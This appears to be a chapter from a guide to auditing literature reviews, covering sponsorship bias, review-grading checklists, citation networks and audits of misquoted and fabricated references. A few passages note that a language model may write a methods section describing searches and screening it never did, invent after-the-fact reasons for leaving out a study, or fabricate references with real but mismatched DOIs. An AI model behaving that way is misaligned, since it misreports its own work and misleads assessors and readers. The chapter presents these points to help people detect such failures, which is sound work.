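A researcher can score the statements in sponsored reviews instead of counting the reviews' conclusions. *Obesity, the Endocannabinoid System, and Bias Arising from Pharmaceutical Sponsorship* (McPartland, 2009) did this for eight reviews of rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that blocks a receptor for the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Each review was by a different US physician who had received money from the manufacturer, Sanofi-Aventis. Three of the reviews disclosed the connection, and two stated that the author had no conflict of interest.

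McPartland listed ten biased statements or omissions that recurred in at least seven of the reviews, and set the contrary evidence beside each. Reviewers called the weight loss "large" or "dramatic". In the trials, people who weighed about 100 kg at the start lost 4.7 kg more on the highest dose than on placebo, and regained most of the weight when they stopped taking the drug. Reviewers described the side effects as mild or left them out, but people on the drug were 2.5 times as likely as those on placebo to drop out because of depressive mood disorders. No reviewer mentioned that the trials had excluded people with depression, who make up about half of those seeking treatment. Scoring statements catches both misreporting and omissions, provided that the scorer knows the field well enough to notice what is missing.

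McPartland also scored the reviews from 1 to 4 with a published questionnaire for detecting bias in medical education. They averaged 3.08, above the cut-off of 2.5 that separates biased from unbiased material. That average deserves less weight than the list of statements. Two of the 13 questions are about undeclared conflicts and visible commercial interests, so the score partly measures the sponsorship it is meant to be compared with. McPartland was also the only author, and he knew that all eight reviewers had taken money from Sanofi-Aventis. He scored no unsponsored reviews, explaining that proving a reviewer had no support from the company would take much more than a web search.

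Different authors made the same unusual mistakes, which suggests a common source. Six of the eight listed fat among the tissues where the receptor is plentiful, and five listed the liver, although most independent studies had found little or none in fat and some had found none in the liver. McPartland suspects a ghostwriter but says that judgement should wait for an editorial board or ethics committee. Physicians who had all read the same company-sponsored research could also have picked up the errors from it.

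While his paper was under review, the company withdrew rimonabant in Europe. US regulators had rejected the drug after finding trial harms in the company's submission that the published articles had left out, including a death the regulators ruled a suicide. An honest reviewer who relied on the published articles would also have missed these harms.

### Whether the sponsor should count against a review

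A review's sponsorship doesn't show that its conclusion is false, so the objection that this is an argument against the person is right on that point. Unaffiliated authors who found no harm from passive smoking were just as right or wrong as affiliated authors who found the same.

But how much weight to give a conclusion still depends on who reached it, as with the glyphosate review. In the passive smoking data, affiliated authors found no harm 94% of the time, so that conclusion from them carries little information. The two affiliated reviews that did not reach it therefore deserve more attention than most. The sweetener reviews show that this caution has to apply to every sponsor with a stake in the result. Reviews funded by the sugar and water industries concluded against sweeteners every time, and a reader who distrusted only sweetener companies would have accepted their conclusions without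 question.

Sponsorship is a reason to check a review. The reader can repeat the search, look at the excluded studies and compare the results with the conclusions. A sponsored review that passes these checks should count as much as any other.

Researchers also disagree about whether funding should itself count as a flaw when grading reviews. Mandrioli and colleagues think it should, since funding predicted the outcome in their sample while the usual quality criteria did not. But they graded quality only as high or low risk of bias, and 26 of the 31 reviews were rated high risk. With so little variation, the grades could explain little of the difference in outcomes. The passive smoking study, which used blinded assessors and a larger sample, makes a better case that sponsorship carries information a quality score misses. However, marking reviews down for their funding would penalise careful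 sponsored reviews along with slanted ones, and give companies less reason to pay for careful work.

### How AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS work

Assessors now mostly grade systematic reviews with one of two checklists. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, set out 16 questions about reviews of medical treatments. The answer is yes or no, with "partial yes" for some, and where a review gives no information the answer is no. They regard seven of the questions as critical:

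- whether the authors registered a protocol before they started
- whether the search was adequate
- whether the authors justified leaving out each excluded study
- whether they assessed the risk of bias in the included studies
- whether they combined the results by suitable statistics
- whether they took the risk of bias into account when interpreting the results
- whether they looked for publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to reach print more often

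A review with one critical flaw is rated low confidence, and a review with two or more is rated critically low. A review with no critical flaws is rated high if it has at most one lesser weakness and moderate if it has more. Shea and colleagues strongly advise against adding the answers up into a score, because a good total can hide a critical flaw. They also let assessors change the list of critical questions to suit the topic, if they do so beforehand.

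ROBIS, the tool from Whiting and colleagues, covers reviews of diagnosis, prognosis and causes of disease as well as treatments. An assessor records low, high or unclear concern in each of four domains: the criteria for including studies, the search and selection, the collection of data and appraisal of studies, and the synthesis. The overall judgement depends partly on whether the review's authors addressed those concerns when they interpreted their findings. A review of the sleeping pill that searched only English-language journals could still be rated at low risk of bias if its authors recognised the problem and made their conclusion more cautious. Under AMSTAR 2, an inadequate search lowers the rating even if the review's authors acknowledge it.

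The questions about the protocol, the search and the excluded studies are the most useful for detecting selectivity. The list of excluded studies is especially helpful because it names studies that readers could otherwise identify only with outside knowledge. Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) point out in *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews* that ROBIS has no question about such a list or about conflicts of interest. ROBIS does prompt assessors to check whether the synthesis left out studies it should have included, and whether the authors stressed results because they were statistically significant.

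AMSTAR 2 has one question on whether the review reports who funded the included studies and another on whether the reviewers declared their own interests. Neither is among the checklist's critical items. Because both are about disclosure, Sullivan's review of sudden infant death, which disclosed Philip Morris's funding, could have earned a yes on the second.

Other AMSTAR 2 questions mostly measure how well a review is reported. A review that describes its included studies in too little detail may still have chosen them fairly. AMSTAR 2 also scores an unreported step as not done, so a review that screened every study twice but didn't mention it gets a "no" for that step.

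Neither tool instructs the assessor to check the review against the included studies. The closest question is whether two people extracted the data, which makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. According to Shea and colleagues, a review with a high rating gives an accurate and comprehensive summary of the available results, but 16 questions about procedure can't establish that the summary is accurate. The summary of all ten sleeping pill trials, with its wrong dose and doubled trial length, could still get a high rating if its authors had followed every step.

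### How far two assessors agree

A rating is only useful if another assessor would give roughly the same one. Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree half the time, so if two assessors agree on 70% of the questions, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4.

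When Shea and colleagues had three pairs of raters apply AMSTAR 2 to 54 reviews, 46 of the 50 kappas were at least moderate, though they varied a lot by question and by pair. Agreement on the original AMSTAR also varied by pair, and *Inter-rater reliability of AMSTAR is dependent on the pair of reviewers* reports kappas from 0.41 to 0.69. In the first trial of ROBIS, two reviewers gave the same judgement in 26 of 40 cases, and only four of the disagreements were between low and high ratings.

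Perry and colleagues had three people apply both tools to 31 reviews of alternative treatments for fibromyalgia and infant colic. Median agreement was 0.61 for each tool, measured with a coefficient similar to kappa. Agreement was nearly perfect on the protocol (0.93) and the list of excluded studies (0.97), partly because the answer was so often no; they found that 28 of the 31 reviews had no adequate list. Agreement was poor on whether reviewers had stated their conflicts of interest (0.34) and whether they had explained differences between studies (0.19). Raters therefore agree most when they only have to check whether a document exists, and least on some questions that need judgement.

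Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews*, report that overall ratings from AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS correlate strongly, and suggest that ROBIS suits assessors who know the topic. Lunny and colleagues applied both tools to 200 published reviews. They rated 73% low or critically low on AMSTAR 2 and 81% at high risk of bias on ROBIS, with directly opposing ratings for 9%. Assessment took a median of 51 minutes per review with AMSTAR 2 and 64 with ROBIS, far more than an ordinary reader will spend.

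### Applying the questions to an AI-written review

Both tools are meant for systematic reviews, but a research agent usually writes something closer to a narrative review. The separate questions are still worth asking, though a reader has to look in different places for the answers.

| Question | Where to find the answer for an AI-written review |
|---|---|
| Does the review state the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome? | In the text |
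| Does it describe the included studies and who funded them? | In the text, though only the studies show whether the description is right |
| Does it discuss weak studies and conflicting results? | In the text |
| Does the conclusion fit the reported results? | In the text |
| Did the criteria exist before the search? | In a dated plan, if the system saved one |
| Was the search wide enough? | In the log of queries and opened pages |
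| Which studies did the system find and leave out? | In the log |
| Did two people select the studies and extract the data? | Nowhere, since the question assumes human authors |
| Did the authors declare their interests? | Nowhere, for the same reason |

Finding out why an agent left a study out is harder than finding the study itself. If a user asks why the agent opened a null trial but never cited it, the model will probably generate a reason on the spot, and that reason may have played no part in the original choice.

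Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second person, since both runs may miss the same things. A different model would be somewhat better, and having a person check a sample of the decisions is closer to what Shea and colleagues intended.

A model has no consulting fees to declare, but the user who typed the question, the company that sells the system, or the business that wrote its standing instructions may have interests of their own. An AI-written review can therefore be as thoroughly commissioned as Sullivan's, and a declaration of interests that covered only "the author" would not disclose this.

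A typical AI-written report has neither a protocol nor a list of excluded studies. Under the official ROBIS guidance, also by Whiting and colleagues, assessors answer "probably no" about prespecified criteria when these appear only in the finished review, and "no" when some or all of the details are missing. Under AMSTAR 2, the missing protocol and the missing list are both critical flaws, so the report is rated critically low even if its claims are accurate. But 25 of the 31 reviews in Perry and colleagues' sample got the same rating, and people wrote all 25, so the rating doesn't show whether an agent's report is more selective than the human review it might replace.

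The checklist score would also be easy to improve for the wrong reasons. A model asked for a methods section can write that it searched three databases, screened the titles in duplicate and excluded 41 studies, whether or not any of this happened. When human authors report such steps, their report is some evidence that they took them, because a false report would put their reputations at risk. A language model faces no such risk, and the same paragraph could turn several answers from no to yes without changing which studies the review cites. An assessor grading an AI-written review should therefore use the log to answer the questions about searching and selecting, and answer no if there is no log.

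## Tracing which studies are cited and which are left out

Drafts and search logs are often unavailable, but anyone can compare a review's reference list with the studies it could have cited. Researchers have done this for single reviews, and for whole literatures by following one claim through every paper that repeats it.

### A map of one claim

In a *claim-specific citation network*, each paper that addresses the claim is a node, and an arrow runs from it to each paper it cites for a statement about the claim. The researcher ignores citations that serve other purposes, such as crediting a method, and then codes each paper by whether it has data that support the claim, has data that weaken it, or only repeats it.

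In the sleeping pill example, the ten trials would be the nodes with data, four supporting the claim that the pill improves sleep and six weakening it. Every later paper stating the claim would be another node, with arrows to the papers it cites. If nearly all the arrows ended at the four favourable trials, the literature as a whole would have the same fault as the four-trial summary.

A citation path is any chain of one or more citations that links one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C. Paths multiply much faster than citations, because a new paper that cites a review adds a path for every chain that already starts at that review. A large number of paths therefore shows that people have repeated a claim often, but it is a poor measure of how much evidence there is.

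### Beta amyloid in muscle

The neurologist Steven Greenberg developed the method to study a belief in his own specialty. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that it also builds up in muscle fibres and injures them in people with the disease inclusion body myositis, and they based treatment trials on that belief. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) searched the medical index PubMed and found 242 papers that addressed the claim. They contained 675 citations about it, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting the claim and only 28 opposing it.

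He then compared four influential papers whose data supported the claim with six whose data weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. The neglected data included results from three independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. In the other seven they found five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres.

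All four supportive papers came from the same laboratory, but so did two of the six neglected ones, so other researchers' trust in that laboratory may not fully explain which papers they cited. One of these two neglected papers reported that immune cells invading the muscle produce beta amyloid, and that they also do so in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The laboratory never cited those data again, although it made 104 citations about beta amyloid to other papers with data.

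Greenberg divides the distortions he found into bias, amplification and invention. He uses *citation bias* in a narrower sense, to mean systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Across 17 papers on animal or cell models of the disease, 31 of the 32 citations to the original data went to the four supportive papers. In one case, researchers engineered mice to overproduce the protein from which beta amyloid is cut. They justified this by citing a report that patients' muscle makes unusually large amounts of the protein's genetic template. They did not cite another paper by the report's authors, which found the template in every other muscle disease examined. If that paper is right, the mice are no more a model of this disease than of the others.

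*Amplification* is the growth of a belief through citations to reviews and other papers that contain no new data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive citation paths grew 777-fold. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. An author who faithfully cites a review for a claim it makes still adds weight to the belief without adding evidence.

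*Invention* is the creation of a fact through citation, and Greenberg describes several forms. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and later authors cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come first. Nine of the 37 citations for claims about this order led to papers that did not discuss it. Some authors presented conference abstracts as full papers, which made unreviewed results look reviewed. In another form, citation diversion, authors cite a study but change its meaning. A team had found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and over ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

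Most of these inventions are quotation errors, which Greenberg could find because he read the sentence containing each citation. Counting citations without reading them will reveal bias and much of the amplification, but will miss diversion.

Greenberg did most of the coding himself, though a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. He also simulated a network in which authors who made the claim also cited the contrary findings, and five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities, though giving a paper more citations is bound to raise its rank. The network can't show whether the claim is true, or whether anyone suppressed the contrary data on purpose. Greenberg thinks that many authors may not have known about the data, because no review mentioned them.

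### Heart patients and fat

Lack of space or time is a poor excuse for omissions in the case Leng (2018) chose for *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, though it could explain some in a literature of 242 papers. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers published four randomised trials of fat-controlled diets for people who already had coronary heart disease. The Oslo trial found fewer repeat heart attacks among patients on the diet, but no significant difference in overall deaths. The researchers who ran the other three trials regarded their results as evidence against such diets. Leng found no further eligible trial before a US consensus conference in 1984, so for about 16 years reviewers had only these four trials to read.

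He collected 62 reviews from those years that discussed at least one of the trials and coded each by how its authors interpreted the trial evidence.

| Reviewers' verdict on the trials | Reviews | Cited only the Oslo trial | Cited all four trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the diet | 28 | 23 | 1 | 33% |
| Conflicting | 17 | 1 | 6 | 68% |
| Do not support the diet | 17 | 3 | 2 | 56% |

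Leng separated the reviews by verdict and found that most of those supporting the diet cited none of the contrary trials. Totals for the whole literature would have hidden much of this, because the two sides received similar numbers of citations, with 57 for the Oslo trial and 64 for the other three combined.

Reviewers may have already believed in the diet and picked the trial that agreed with them. Or they may have read only the Oslo trial, perhaps because they found it in somebody else's reference list, and concluded that the diet worked. Either way, readers of those 23 reviews got a selective summary. Leng says that none of this bears on what is now known about diet and heart disease, which rests on much later work.

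### Bisphenol A and the pull of positive findings

In *Selective citation in scientific literature*, Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019) studied a larger and more typical literature, on whether bisphenol A, a chemical used in food containers and can linings, harms human health. They found 169 papers and counted 12,432 possible citations from one paper to another that was already online. Authors made 808 of these citations, or 6.5%.

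Researchers can study what makes a citation more likely by also counting the citations that papers could have made but didn't. In a study of 169 papers on bisphenol A, Urlings and colleagues found that authors were about 1.5 times as likely to cite a paper that concluded the chemical was harmful as one that concluded it was not. The difference remained after adjusting for study design, which they used as a proxy for quality. Authorship mattered more. Authors were about five times as likely to cite their own papers as other people's, and about three times as likely to cite a paper by someone with high standing in the field as one by someone little known. Sixty of the papers received no citations from the others.

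Unlike in the diet reviews, agreement between the citing and cited papers made no clear difference to whether a paper was cited. Authors who found no harm also seem to have preferred to cite positive findings. An honest author can therefore help skew citations toward a claim while arguing against it.

The preference extends beyond this chemical. *Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined results from many fields and found that papers whose authors claimed support for their hypothesis were cited 2.7 times as often as others. But 11 of the 52 studies it reviewed found no citation bias and 12 had mixed results, so a checker shouldn't assume that the bias exists in a given literature.

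### Two numbers about irrigation

Some claims spread even when there are no contrary studies to leave out. Papers on farming and water often begin by stating that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced both figures through 3,693 documents published since 1966. They sorted the documents by whether each one contained original data for the figure, cited another source for it, gave it without a source, or did not contain it.

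Only about 1.5% of the documents that authors cited for the figures provided data. For the 40% figure, about 40% of citation paths ended in a document that did not contain the number, and another 40% in one that gave it without data or a source. For the 70% figure, each share was about 30%. A United Nations report from 2014 appeared at least six times as the source for the 40% figure, which it does not contain. One paper backed the 70% figure with 23 citations, eight of which led to documents without it. (The formula printed in the methods counts documents, not paths, so some could count twice. With fewer citations than documents in each network, this would probably change the totals little.)

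The earliest source Puy and colleagues found with data for the 40% figure was a book by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich, who estimated how much of the world's *grain* would need to come from irrigated land in the year 2000. A forecast about grain is very different from a measurement of all crops, but later authors are very unlikely to have misread him, since only one document in the network cited him.

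Authors also changed the figures as they passed them on. In about 9% of paths, someone turned a cautious statement such as "40–45%" or "up to 40%" into a plain fact, and in about 8%, someone did the reverse. This near balance looks more like careless copying than an attempt to persuade, because authors who were exaggerating should have removed caution far more often than they added it.

Both numbers were poorly sourced, but one was less accurate than the other. When Puy and colleagues recalculated them from available data, the share of wheat and maize grown under irrigation ranged from 18% to 50% and was below 40% in most simulations. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, but 95% of the simulations fell between 70% and 85%. The familiar 70% is therefore near the low end of the plausible range and is unlikely to overstate irrigation's share, though hardly any of the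 documents cited for it could have shown that.

### A test for a single review

Building a citation network takes months, but a reader can check a single review using only its reference list and the studies it could have cited. Authors can't cite everything, since journals often limit references, but *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (2017) suggests that they should ideally cite a representative sample.

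*Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) describes how, in 1987, Gøtzsche applied this standard to reports of arthritis drug trials. For each report, he compared the share of its references that favoured the new drug with the share among all earlier trials of the same two drugs. He counted only trials published more than two years before the report, to allow time for writing and publication. The share favouring the new drug was higher among the references in 44 reports, lower in 22, and the same in 10.

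That comparison gives the direction of a lean but not how surprising it is in a single review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a literature has 60 studies, 20 of them contrary to the usual claim. A review cites 15 of the 60, and only one of the 15 is contrary. A representative list would have had about five (15 × 20/60). If the author had picked 15 studies blindly, the chance of drawing exactly *k* contrary ones would be

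P(k) = C(20, k) × C(40, 15 − k) / C(60, 15)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top line counts the ways to pick k of the 20 contrary studies and fill the other places from the 40 supportive ones. The bottom line counts all possible lists of 15. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. It gives 0.08% for no contrary studies and 0.87% for one, so the chance of one or fewer is about 0.9%. Had the review cited two contrary studies, the chance of so few would have been about 5%, and with three it would have been 17%, which is unremarkable.

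The same formula applies to the sleeping pill summary, which cites four trials from a set of four favourable and six null ones. There are 210 ways to choose four trials from ten, and only one leaves out every null trial, so the chance of picking all four favourable trials at random is 1 in 210.

Selective citation is harder to detect in short reference lists. If authors favour supportive studies by a factor of 1.5, as in the bisphenol A literature, the 15 references would contain about 3.75 contrary studies on average instead of five. A reader could not distinguish that difference from chance in one review, but across hundreds of reviews it would change which studies people know about. The test is even weaker for Leng's reviews, because a reviewer who cites one of the four trials at random will pick the Oslo trial a quarter of the time.

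### What a low probability leaves open

A result of 0.9% means that blind choice would rarely produce such a list, not that there is a 99.1% chance the author was biased. Someone who tests 500 fairly chosen lists of this kind should expect four or five to look this bad. Competent authors also don't choose blindly, and some of their reasons for preferring one study to another are good.

The contrary studies may be weaker. Suppose that only 25 of the 60 studies are large enough to be informative, that three of those 25 are contrary, and that the author cited only from the 25. The chance of citing one or fewer contrary studies then rises from 0.9% to 35%, even though the reference list is the same. The author should have stated this size rule and applied it to supportive and contrary studies alike. A checker can see whether the supportive studies on the list meet it.

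A trial's age can also affect whether it is cited. Gøtzsche cites a study which found that reviewers of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite unsupportive trials as supportive ones. All seven trials in adults from before 1980 were supportive and six of the seven later ones were not, so the reviewers may just have preferred recent work.

Contrary studies may also be harder to obtain, because they appeared in a minor journal, in another language or behind a paywall. This explains why they were left out, but it doesn't excuse the conclusion, because readers still get a skewed picture. Gøtzsche could rule out several of these explanations for his arthritis trials, because the favoured references did not use better methods and the publications containing the neglected trials were not hard to find or borrow.

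A review can also pass the test and still be selective, because the test gives every study equal weight. Of 44 reports of trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, only seven cited the largest earlier trial, which was 28 times the median size. A list with the right proportion of contrary studies could easily omit the most important one. The test also counts a contrary study even when the author cites it as confirmation, as three authors did in Greenberg's network.

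### A complete set and a fair coding

Both the network and the single-review test depend on a complete set of studies and a defensible coding of each one. Following reference lists from paper to paper misses studies that nobody cites, so Urlings and colleagues instead relied on a broad search of a single database, though they knew this would also miss some papers.

Even specialists find it difficult to include every relevant study. Gøtzsche found that a review of citation bias by Duyx and colleagues had missed two of his group's papers on the subject. Both had "reference bias", one of the review's search terms, in the title, and three of the studies in the review cited one of them.

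How the papers are coded can also change the result. Urlings and colleagues coded the 169 bisphenol A papers in two ways. The first coding used the authors' conclusions, and 92 papers found harm while 28 found none. The second used the statistical significance of the main results, which could be scored for 123 papers. Of these, 40 were positive, 36 were negative and 47 were mixed. Contrary papers make up 17% of the literature under the first coding and 29% of the scored papers under the second. A reference list with 17% contrary papers would therefore look representative under the first coding and slanted under the second, so the checker should choose the coding before looking at the list.

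Software can do part of this work. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to code each citing sentence as supporting, contrasting or only mentioning the cited work, and found that six language models wrote fewer critical citations than human authors. The judge agreed moderately well with the majority of three human annotators (a kappa of 0.60), but a second judge put the models' share of contrasting citations at 5–10%, compared with 11–17% for the first. The judges saw the citing sentence and its context but no information about the cited paper, so their labels describe how an author used a study, which may differ from what the study found.

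### Checking the references of an AI-written review

The single-review test doesn't require cooperation from the company that built the AI system. A checker who has not seen the review searches for the relevant studies, preferably in a different index from the one the agent used, since both may otherwise miss the same studies. Someone then codes the direction of each study's results without knowing whether the review cites the study. Later research has used similar comparisons to measure the recall of AI tools, but the coding is also needed to determine the direction of the missing results.

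Gøtzsche's two-year allowance would be far too long for an agent that has just searched the web. For a model that writes without searching, the fair cut-off is the end of its training data.

If the log is available, the checker can run the test twice, comparing the reference list first with all the studies and then with only those the agent could open. If contrary studies are underrepresented in the first comparison but not the second, the likely cause is access, and the remedy is a better source of full texts. If they are underrepresented in both, the problem is probably how the agent chose among the studies it could open.

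An agent can also repeat the task, which human authors rarely do. A single reference list with only one contrary study among 15 might be due to chance. Chance is no longer a reasonable explanation if the agent writes twenty reviews on the same question and nearly all of them omit the same contrary studies, but those studies might still be weak or the agent might not have access to them.

AI-written reports often cite news articles, agency web pages and other reviews alongside original studies. Three such sources may all depend on the same trial, so the checker should trace each one to its data before counting it. For example, an agent might write that irrigation accounts for 70% of the world's freshwater withdrawals and link to an official report containing that sentence. The citation is faithful, and an LLM judge would rightly pass it. A checker using Puy and colleagues' categories would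 also check where the report got the number. Most of the citation chains that Puy and colleagues traced did not lead to data.

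## Auditing references for misreported and non-existent sources

Since the 1980s, doctors and journal editors have checked citations in ordinary medical articles against their sources, as Greenberg did for a single claim. They sample claims on any subject to estimate how often writers misreport what they cite.

### Checking quotations by hand

Auditors draw a random sample of articles or reference-list entries and find the sentences that rely on each entry. They call each of these sentences a *quotation*. They then obtain the source and look for a passage that supports the sentence. In most audits, two people do this independently, so it is possible to measure how often they agree.

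The raters also grade errors by severity. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) counts an error as major if the source fails to support the sentence that cites it, is unrelated to it, or contradicts it. One article cited a paper to show that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the paper was about treatment and never mentioned causes. Another compared lead levels in its human subjects with those "usually associated" with kidney failure, but the study it cited was of rats whose kidney failure had persisted after their lead levels returned to normal.

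Minor errors are small inaccuracies and simplifications that leave the source's meaning more or less intact. In one of Mogull's examples, "42 patients" should have been 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In another, an article reported no link between vitamin A in the blood and cancer, but the cited study had looked only at breast cancer. Classing this second error as minor seems too lenient, because the overgeneralisation would mislead anyone who wanted to know about lung cancer.

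Auditors also disagree about whether to count secondary quotations as errors, which is one reason their totals are hard to compare. In a secondary quotation, a writer cites a review for a result that the review took from another source. The claim may be accurate, but a reader who opens the review finds only a citation to that source.

### How often people misreport their sources

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 audits covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0% contain a major error.

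Error rates vary widely between audits. The 95% confidence interval for the total error rate runs from 14.1% to 20.0%, but that describes only how precisely the average is known. A new audit of the same kind would probably find a rate between 5% and 46%, the prediction interval. Error rates were only slightly lower in more influential journals, so a journal's reputation doesn't help readers much.

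Baethge and Jergas found no improvement between 1984 and 2022. Their error rate is lower than the 25.4% in their own 2015 meta-analysis mostly because they changed the denominator. Many auditors had divided the number of errors by the number of references they sampled, but writers use each reference 1.56 times on average. If 100 references produce 25 errors, that method gives an error rate of 25%, but the references support about 156 quotations, so the true rate is 16%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the 28 older studies with quotations as the denominator, they got 17.0%.

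Baethge and Jergas had to estimate that denominator for 22 of the 46 studies, which may have made the total too low. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the other 24. Mogull, who pooled 15 studies and left out secondary quotations where he could, found an error rate of 14.5%. He classed about 65% of the errors as major, or roughly 9% of all quotations, close to Baethge and Jergas's 8.0%.

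These numbers depend on the raters' judgement. Agreement between raters was good on average, with a kappa of 0.73, but only seven of the 46 studies reported it. Baethge and Jergas think agreement may be better for major errors than for minor ones, so the 8.0% for major errors is probably the safer figure.

Few of the errors concerned trivial points. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message and 74% were of intermediate importance. Such errors can still be honest mistakes, since a writer under time pressure can misread a source, or rewrite a paragraph and forget that the reference belonged to the old version.

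This is the best available human baseline for judging AI-written summaries, but most of the audits examined original research articles, and few examined reviews. A trial's results can still be valid if the introduction misreports a source, whereas a review consists almost entirely of statements about other people's work. Too few reviews have been checked to know whether their authors read sources more carefully than other authors do, or less carefully because they handle so many.

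Comparisons also have to use the same definition of an error. An AI system with unsupported claims in 10% of its citations would do better than the human total of 16.9% but worse than the human rate of 8.0% for major errors, which is the fairer comparison. Later audits of research agents often use looser or stricter definitions.

### How many claims to check

A reader with one review and a free afternoon can do a small version of the same audit. If a share *p* of the quotations is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is

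(1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 16.9%, a reader who checks 20 quotations in a typical medical article has about a 2.5% chance (0.831²⁰) of finding no errors. The rate for major errors is 8%, so the chance of finding none of those is about 19% (0.92²⁰).

If none of *n* checked claims is wrong, the *rule of three* gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below roughly 3/n. This limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of *n* claims would contain no errors only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table uses the exact solution, which is slightly lower for small samples.

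| Claims checked | Chance of a clean sample if 16.9% are wrong | Chance of a clean sample if 8% are wrong | Highest error rate a clean sample leaves plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 43% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 19% | 14% |
| 40 | 0.06% | 3.6% | 7% |
| 60 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% |

Twenty clean claims are therefore compatible with an error rate of 14%, which is not much better than the human average. Ruling out a major error rate of 8% takes 36 clean claims. A few errors in a small sample are just as hard to interpret. Three errors in 20 claims is a rate of 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%, which covers both a very careful writer and a very careless one.

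The 2.5% figure also holds only if the text has exactly the average error rate, but error rates vary between texts. Suppose half of all articles have an error rate of 5% and the other half 28.8%, which still averages 16.9%. A randomly chosen article then has about an 18% chance of yielding a clean sample of 20, and nearly all the articles that do so come from the half with the lower error rate.

The auditor also has to choose the claims at random. Checking the most surprising ones is a good way to find errors, and often the best use of an hour, but the auditor learns little from it about how common errors are.

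### References to works that do not exist

Checking whether a source exists takes far less judgement than checking whether it supports a claim. Software can look up every title in millions of reference lists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University decided to try this after an AI app he was using to polish a paper inserted a made-up reference. Several reviewers missed it before an editor noticed, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

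"Fabricated citations: an audit across 2·5 million biomedical papers", a research letter by Topaz and his colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covers 2.47 million papers that had appeared since January 2023 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and compared it with the title in the reference. If the two didn't match, the software applied further filters and then searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers called a reference fabricated if its title turned up in none of the four, and recorded an ordinary reference error if the work existed but the identifier belonged to something else.

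An audit of 97.1 million checkable references found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. In 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 one in 277. Most affected papers had only one or two, but in one paper on urinary surgery 18 of the 30 checked references were fake. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and carried the names of real urologists, so a reader could not have spotted them just by reading them.

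If one reference in a list of 50 is invented, a random sample of 20 has only a 40% chance of including it. Looking up a title takes seconds, so it makes sense to look up every reference and use sampling only for the slower check of whether sources support the claims they are cited for.

Review articles were affected 57% more often than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. That is worrying for anyone who relies on reviews, but it doesn't show that review authors are more careless. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, which makes at least one fake more likely, so the rate per reference could be the same or even lower.

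Software determined which references were fake. Its precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be real. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at Cochrane, told Retraction Watch for *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter lacked considerable detail about the methods. Practical Neurology points out that Topaz and colleagues also did not estimate how many fakes the software missed.

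The auditors probably missed a great many invented references. HealthDay (2026) reports that they excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives to each article it lists. An invented article has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if the writer, an AI tool or a publisher's software had attached one to it. The excluded references may therefore contain most of the fakes. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Retraction Watch's story, giving the example of a materials science paper with at least nine invented references.

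AI tools can attach real identifiers to invented works. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for reviews on mental health, and it fabricated 35 of its 176 references. It gave a DOI, a permanent link code, for 33 of the fakes, and 21 of those led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Checking a reference therefore requires confirming that the title on the linked page matches, as well as that the link works.

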